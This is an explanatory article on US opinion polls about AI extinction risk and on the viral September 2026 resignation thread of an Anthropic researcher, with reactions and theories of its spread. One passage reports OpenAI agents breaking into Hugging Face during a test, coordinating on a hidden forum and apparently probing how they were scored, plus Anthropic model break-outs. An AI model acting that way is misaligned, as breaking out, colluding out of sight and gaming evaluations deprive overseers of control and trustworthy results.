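American opinion polls on AI have produced very different results. In September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A few months earlier, only 6% of voters had counted AI among their two most important issues. The pollsters had asked three different questions: whether AI could end humanity, how likely that is, and whether AI matters more than other issues. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can be concerned about it, think it unlikely, and still base their vote on another issue, such as health care.

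### Whether people think extinction is possible

In summer 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules for AI, published a YouGov survey in which 76% of registered American voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) hardly differed, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the radio station WIOD.

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It combines the 38% of adults who were very concerned and the 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording hedges twice and sets no date, so people can say they are concerned while thinking the chance is tiny.

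The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people might use it to report how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. The organisation instead asked 2,444 American adults, in an online poll in April 2023, how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

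People who fear for human survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than a machine with the wrong goals. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it to harm others. So the 73% probably includes many people who haven't heard the argument about superintelligence or don't accept it.

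### How likely people think it is

Fewer people agree when pollsters ask about likelihood, and the share depends heavily on the time limit. In spring 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a time limit, and 44% answered "very" or "somewhat" likely. Rethink Priorities, which asked about fixed periods, estimated that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten.

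The highest figure for likelihood comes from an October 2025 Yahoo News survey by YouGov. More than half of adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). About eight months later, barely a quarter of registered voters called extinction likely in a poll by the magazine The Argument (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The two polls used different wording and sampled different groups. Fear of extinction probably did not halve between them, since YouGov's regular question on the subject showed no fall.

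| Interviews | Poll | People asked | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | Extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov | 1,770 adults | AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
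| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Politico and Public First | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| 9 to 13 October 2026 | ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The last two results are closer than they look. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarized Politico's findings as showing that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. That majority combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly do so, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. The first two groups total 37%, close to the 33% who saw a "high risk" in October. Answer formats can shift such results considerably, as AI Impacts found when it replaced sliders with buttons.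 But in both polls, roughly a third of Americans seem to have considered the danger serious.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) ("People want to slow AI development") reports that between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. Public First also asked about pausing AI development, and support ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* ("Politico poll shows Americans' fears about artificial intelligence") mistakenly gives the 50.8% of Britons who wanted a pause as the share who saw the risk.

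The October poll asked about several risks, so they can be compared without differences between pollsters affecting the results. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater inequality, with extinction ranking last. AI also ranked low in 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, putting it behind nuclear war (42%), climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

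A broader question does not always attract more agreement. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% had the same concern about AI, which is only one technology. The four-point gap could be chance, but the first figure should have been much higher, because "a technology" includes nuclear weapons. When YouGov (2025) let 1,128 Americans name up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 55% included nuclear war. Many people probably take "technology" to mean computers and phones.

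Wording can also matter less than expected. In April 2023, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in some AI development after reading that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. YouGov then tested three versions of the question, and support stayed between 58% and 61%. Rethink Priorities found 51% support and suggested that its more neutral wording was the reason. That explanation is less convincing because the YouGov version that mentioned opponents of the pause still got 60%. The two organisations also recruited people in different ways.

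### Whether opinion has shifted

Pollsters can tell whether opinion has changed only by repeating a question in the same words, and they have rarely done this for AI, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes. In the best series on extinction, they ask how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned in polls including YouGov (2023), YouGov (2024), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

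| Interviews | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2024 | 39% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

Concern was almost the same in spring 2026 as three years earlier, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter was in the news. In between, it fell by about ten points, to a low in YouGov's December 2024 poll. It had changed little by March 2025 but then rose six points by June, before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September. From June 2025 to April 2026, which includes the book's release and publicity campaign, concern rose by only two points. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the book may have had a small effect that the polls could not detect, but there is no sign of a large one.

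Answers to a more general question from the Pew Research Center followed a different pattern. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, to 52% by the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and was 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nearly all of the rise from 37% in 2021 happened within about eight months, although SmarterArticles describes it as steady. The share who expected AI to mean fewer jobs rose more recently, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

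In early September 2026, warnings from employees of AI companies dominated the news. There seem to be no overall figures from a pollster that asked about extinction with the same wording shortly before and after. A single poll taken afterward cannot show a change, though SmarterArticles cites Politico's 63% as evidence that the warnings "did move the numbers".

The closest test is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%, a fall small enough to be due to chance. These results suggest that the warnings did not make people much gloomier about AI in daily life, though people may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their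 answer to this question.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found in March that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival. Because the two questions differed, the lower September figure does not mean that concern fell.

The long-term change is clearer within political groups. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This comparison covers three years, so it cannot show how much of the change was due to the September warnings. Other polls that autumn also found a political divide. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big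 benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. President Trump had by then dismissed such warnings as a hoax, which may have discouraged some of his supporters from agreeing with them, though no poll tested this.

### Why belief and importance come apart

Most people don't expect AI to destroy humanity, which partly explains why they carry on as before. Advocates and critics often ask why people do so, on the mistaken assumption that most expect extinction. Of the polls in the first table, only the Yahoo survey found a majority who called extinction likely. Even people who call it likely seldom treat AI as an important issue.

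The Argument's poll measured both belief and importance in the same voters. It found that 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI in their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, since 25% called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. So AI was a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who called extinction likely (2 out of 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but voters who believed AI would probably end humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to name it as a top issue.

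Some of these answers may be shallow, because many people have never thought about the subject before a pollster asks and must form an opinion in seconds. Rethink Priorities warned of "pseudo-opinions" for this reason. The large differences between polls fit this explanation, as does the finding that few people worry about AI in daily life. Pollsters could test the explanation by asking the same people again a few weeks later, since people with firm beliefs should mostly repeat their answers.

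Others may sincerely expect extinction, but not soon. Most of these questions set no time limit, and Rethink Priorities found that respondents considered extinction much less likely within ten years than within 50. A voter who thinks the danger is a century away may reasonably worry more about paying this year's rent.

Helplessness is a third possible explanation. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, suggests that some threats are so big that people act as if they didn't exist, and describes Londoners calmly reading books. Their calm is weak evidence of helplessness, since people who didn't believe the warnings would also be calm. The polls do show reasons why people might feel helpless. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in October 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. Voters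 who expect the same result from both parties gain nothing by voting on the issue, however afraid they are. But none of these polls included a question about whether people thought anything could reduce the danger.

Needs that affect voters now, such as a bill or an illness, probably also compete with AI for their attention. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 61% of Americans thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry was more closely associated with expecting general harm from AI than with expecting extinction, perhaps because people can imagine losing a job and plan for it. Jain argues that AI will remain a theoretical danger to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of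 *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

The way pollsters measure importance can also hide concern. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from 16 options, and then the second biggest. These questions miss voters who care about AI but would rank it third. Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries asked about 16 fixed topics, and AI was not one of them. It found that 61% worried a great deal about health care, but it has no comparable figure for AI. SmarterArticles nonetheless treats AI's absence from the survey as evidence that people don't care about it.

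Voters support action on AI even though they give the issue low importance. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. In Engagious's focus groups, support for regulation did not depend on fear of a catastrophe. A government could therefore regulate AI without upsetting many voters, but it may also lose few votes if it does nothing.

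### The November 2026 elections

American politicians had a practical reason to care about the difference, because voters chose a new Congress in November 2026. In June, Ipsos found that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted its development to slow down. But AI and data centres were not near the top when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds, according to the news digest TokenFeed.

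In April, Americans trusted Democrats and Republicans about equally to handle AI, but by October Democrats had an advantage on the issue. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 26% trusted Democrats more and 19% trusted Republicans more. Two-thirds also disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Disapproval was highest among Democrats, at 92%, but most of them had many other reasons to vote against his party.

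Data centres were the AI issue with the clearest local target. In the same poll, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills, lost jobs and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Voters could act on any of these immediate harms without having an opinion about superintelligence.

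Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

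## The resignation that went viral in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before those elections, a little-known researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a seven-part thread on X that drew more than 170 million views. Within days, people were asking about human extinction at a Bible study group in Miami and a field hockey match in New Jersey, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*.

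### The thread

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which developers feed a model huge amounts of text, images and code. He had come across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a group of rationalists in London, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

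He first accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. In the third post he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives express this fear in private but tone it down for the press. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He hoped that American companies could agree to slow down, but warned that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities. Finally, he asked other researchers to speak up.

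By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). One person can account for several views, and many people probably scrolled past, although the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) equated the first 100 million views with 100 million people.

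### Agreement and resistance

Coxon's main claim was about what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. His reply came about 83 minutes after the thread began, judging by X's time-based post numbers. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stricter regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

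Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, described Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but the Hindustan Times profile reports that he had left in late August for METR, which tests AI systems independently.

On 12 September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to improve their most powerful models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*, he feared that a swarm of rogue agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He promised outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI and ruled out selling its shares to the public in 2026. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

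The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo noted, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Amodei did not want to halt training. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

Politicians reacted within 48 hours. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. President Trump blamed "negative forces" and then a "SICK conspiracy" against AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States.

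David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that they had selfish reasons to be careful, because a cyberattack by their products could expose them to huge lawsuits. Sacks was right that nobody was forcing the companies to race, but each feared that its rivals would carry on, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

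### Earlier warnings

Other researchers had left AI companies with similar messages and received much less attention. The view counts come mainly from Lichtenberg.

| Warning | Message | Personal cost | Support from insiders | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Human-level AI may be much closer than he had thought | His job at Google | Company heads signed CAIS's extinction statement that month | No figure; he spoke to The New York Times |
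| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI put "shiny products" before safety | His job at OpenAI | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | 6.1 million |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, 2024 | OpenAI could not be relied on to act responsibly | Their jobs; Kokotajlo also risked most of his wealth | Other former employees gave similar warnings | No figure |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" from AI and other dangers | His job at Anthropic | No prominent support reported | About 1 million |
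| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI's makers believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | His job and unvested Anthropic shares | Hubinger and others agreed within hours | More than 170 million |

Coxon was the least distinguished of these speakers. Hinton had helped to invent modern AI, and Leike had led a safety team. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. So fame and seniority can't explain why his warning spread the furthest.

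Agreement among insiders was not new either. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support the development of tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. They warned that AI might advance beyond human understanding or control but did not write that anyone might die, and the statement drew a much smaller reaction than Coxon did.

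### Why this one spread

Small differences in how readily people share a post can greatly affect how far it spreads. Suppose each repost leads on average to k further reposts. If ten people start sharing a post and k is 0.9, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 100 reposts. If k is 0.99, the total is 1,000. So when people are 10% more likely to repost something, it can get ten times as many reposts. A few modest advantages could therefore explain why Coxon's thread drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

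Recent incidents probably provided one. In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had accidentally given them an impossible task, according to Centrum.cz's *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo* ("Experts described how AI could wipe out humanity"). The agents set up a hidden forum and exchanged more than 70,000 messages to coordinate their work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the forum and about 700 in the attack. The Czech article describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic announced break-outs by its own models soon afterwards, and disclosed a fourth in the week Coxon resigned.

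These events gave people a real example of AI acting against its makers' wishes. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, Amodei cited it in his essay, and Engagious found that it made catastrophe seem more plausible to focus groups. But most participants had not heard of the attack in August, so it had probably not prepared the public as a whole for Coxon's message. It may still have prepared journalists and the people on X who shared the thread first. If so, people who already knew about the attack should have been more likely to share the thread.

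AI had also just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought that this and the break-in had made outsiders more ready to care about AI. The timing fits that explanation, but there is little other evidence that AI's success in mathematics had this effect. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but Sharma's warning seven months later drew only a million views.

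Coxon may have seemed credible because he gave up his Anthropic shares. He left two months before they would have vested, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. Walster's experiments suggest that people trust a speaker who acts against his own interests. But Coxon discussed the shares in an interview after posting, so many early readers knew only that he had quit. Kokotajlo had taken a larger financial risk in 2024, when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI and expected to lose most of his wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep his shares. The money Coxon gave up therefore doesn't explain why he reached so many more people than Kokotajlo did.

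paddo credits the replies instead. A resignation letter contains one person's claim, but once Hubinger had agreed and named a probability, readers had the same claim from the person responsible for the problem. This fits the contrast with Sharma, and also the results of the July statement if a quarrel in public is more interesting than a list of signatures. To test it, X could publish the thread's views minute by minute. If Hubinger's reply mattered, growth should have sped up after the first 83 minutes.

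Fear and simplicity probably helped the post spread too. Leike wrote about safety culture and Sharma about a world in peril, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone and named a date. Warnings about extinction had come last in message tests, but a post can go viral even if most people dislike it, as long as enough people share it.

An earlier post complicates several of these explanations. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening*, a long essay on X about AI progress. It drew well over 100 million views, according to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026). Shumer had not resigned from anything, and the essay appeared five months before the Hugging Face break-in. An alarming post about AI could evidently reach a huge audience without a personal sacrifice, a recent break-in or brevity. But Shumer wrote about the speed of AI progress, so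 his success doesn't show that a warning of extinction would have spread in February.

Others saw an organised campaign. Ben Goertzel (2026), who has long worked on building human-level AI, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had been an effective altruist before he was an AI researcher and had timed his exit with the movement's help. He pointed to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. He also cited a $20,159 grant to Coxon in 2022, but admitted that the exact figure was online gossip. Epelboin (2026), in *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?* ("Humanity destroyed by AI?"), suspected an effort to protect American companies from freely available Chinese models.

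The publicity was partly organised. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Coxon had revised the posts with a friend and asked about ten people to share them, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* ("Now everyone knows him"), and Kokotajlo reposted them to 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Coxon said he had consulted others but made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response.

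Goertzel's evidence weakens one popular version of the story, in which an ordinary programmer saw something at work that changed his mind. But it doesn't explain the size of the audience. Many of the same people had promoted earlier statements, books and videos, and none of these had spread as widely. Lambert thought the launch was normal media coordination and that nobody involved expected the result. Researchers could find out how much the network contributed by tracing the first few thousand reposts and counting how many came from accounts with ties to it.

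Chance almost certainly affected how far Coxon's thread spread. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. They divided some of the listeners into eight groups, whose members could see which songs others in their group had downloaded. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Coxon's thread might likewise have reached only a few million people if a handful of early readers had missed it.

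Researchers could show randomly chosen people versions of the thread with and without Hubinger's reply, the resignation or the words about killing everyone, then compare how many shared each version. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. For now, insider confirmation and the blunt claim about death are the advantages that best distinguish Coxon's thread from the other resignations, and the summer's incidents probably made both more effective.

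### What people learned

Coxon said that AI would soon be superhuman, improve itself and acquire power. He did not explain why it would have harmful goals or resist being switched off. He came closest when he asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", a phrase that means little to a reader who doesn't know how companies train AI.

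Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the thread contained no proof, no specific examples and nothing for the public or regulators to act on. The last complaint is slightly unfair, because Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, so he could not have supplied much proof of misconduct.

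Readers noticed that the warning left out steps. RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns* (2026) reports that one reader asked how AI could kill everyone without a nuclear or biological weapon, and another asked whether AI would "magically become a physical entity". Coxon told CBS News that a sufficiently advanced intelligence would be "smart enough to kill us", which gives listeners no reason to think it would try to.

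Journalists tried to supply the missing explanation. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explained that an AI need not be conscious or malicious to be dangerous, using the example of a capable system with an environmental goal that omits things people value. To show how AI could kill people, the economics blog Noahpinion described an angry teenager using it to order a deadly virus from a laboratory. The scenario is easy to picture, but the harmful goal is the teenager's, so a reader could accept it and still not know why an AI might cause harm on its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) explained that companies don't understand the systems they build and hope to use them to build better ones. It introduced the danger with *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, films many advocates blame for misleading people.

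Some readers looked for more information. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record, and Soares's publisher told him that he had sold more books on the Wednesday after the thread than in a usual week. Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% in September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* ("How to survive an AI apocalypse?"), but from an unknown and probably small base. Even if the Wikipedia article had received 100,000 views in a day, that would be only about 0.06% of the thread's views.

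No published survey seems to have asked people who had read about Coxon to explain the argument. Polls on concern or likelihood don't show whether people understood it, because someone can answer them after reading only his third post. Readers' questions suggest that far more people learned the conclusion than the reasoning. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent one of Coxon's television interviews to her group chats, where a few friends agreed with her and others didn't "necessarily get it or believe it".

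### Counter-messages and Congress

A warning that rests on insiders' authority is easy to answer by attacking the insiders. Four days after the thread, *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) accused billionaires of profiting from panic. In October, *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) again raised the suspicion that such warnings are also advertising. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) blamed the industry for imposing the story on the public. These criticisms fit a company that warns of doom while selling shares, as Anthropic did in November, better than they fit Coxon, who had left the industry and suggested a ban.

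Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. That is a reasonable objection to treating a pretraining researcher as an authority on extinction, but Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues said. Gary Marcus thought Coxon had exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies plausible. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismissed the insiders' percentages, saying nobody has any basis for assigning them.

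Steven Pinker challenged the reasoning itself in an open letter to Scott Alexander, objecting that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will eventually surpass people. His reply answers the claim that nobody can compare intelligences, but does not show how quickly a machine could get past the need for slow experiments. Pinker continued the exchange on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay about the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

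Legislation moved much more slowly than public attention. Sanders and Casar had announced their plan for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before the thread, so Coxon did not inspire it. They introduced the bill later that month. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. But the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess, and the newsletter Understanding AI called it unlikely that any AI law would pass before the new year.

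The warnings continued after the elections. In late November Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry would probably have to change course, and protesters in London held a March Against AI Extinction. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said whether Meta would slow down or whether governments should force it to. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, said that Congress could not wait until 2027, and Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the news site Common Dreams.
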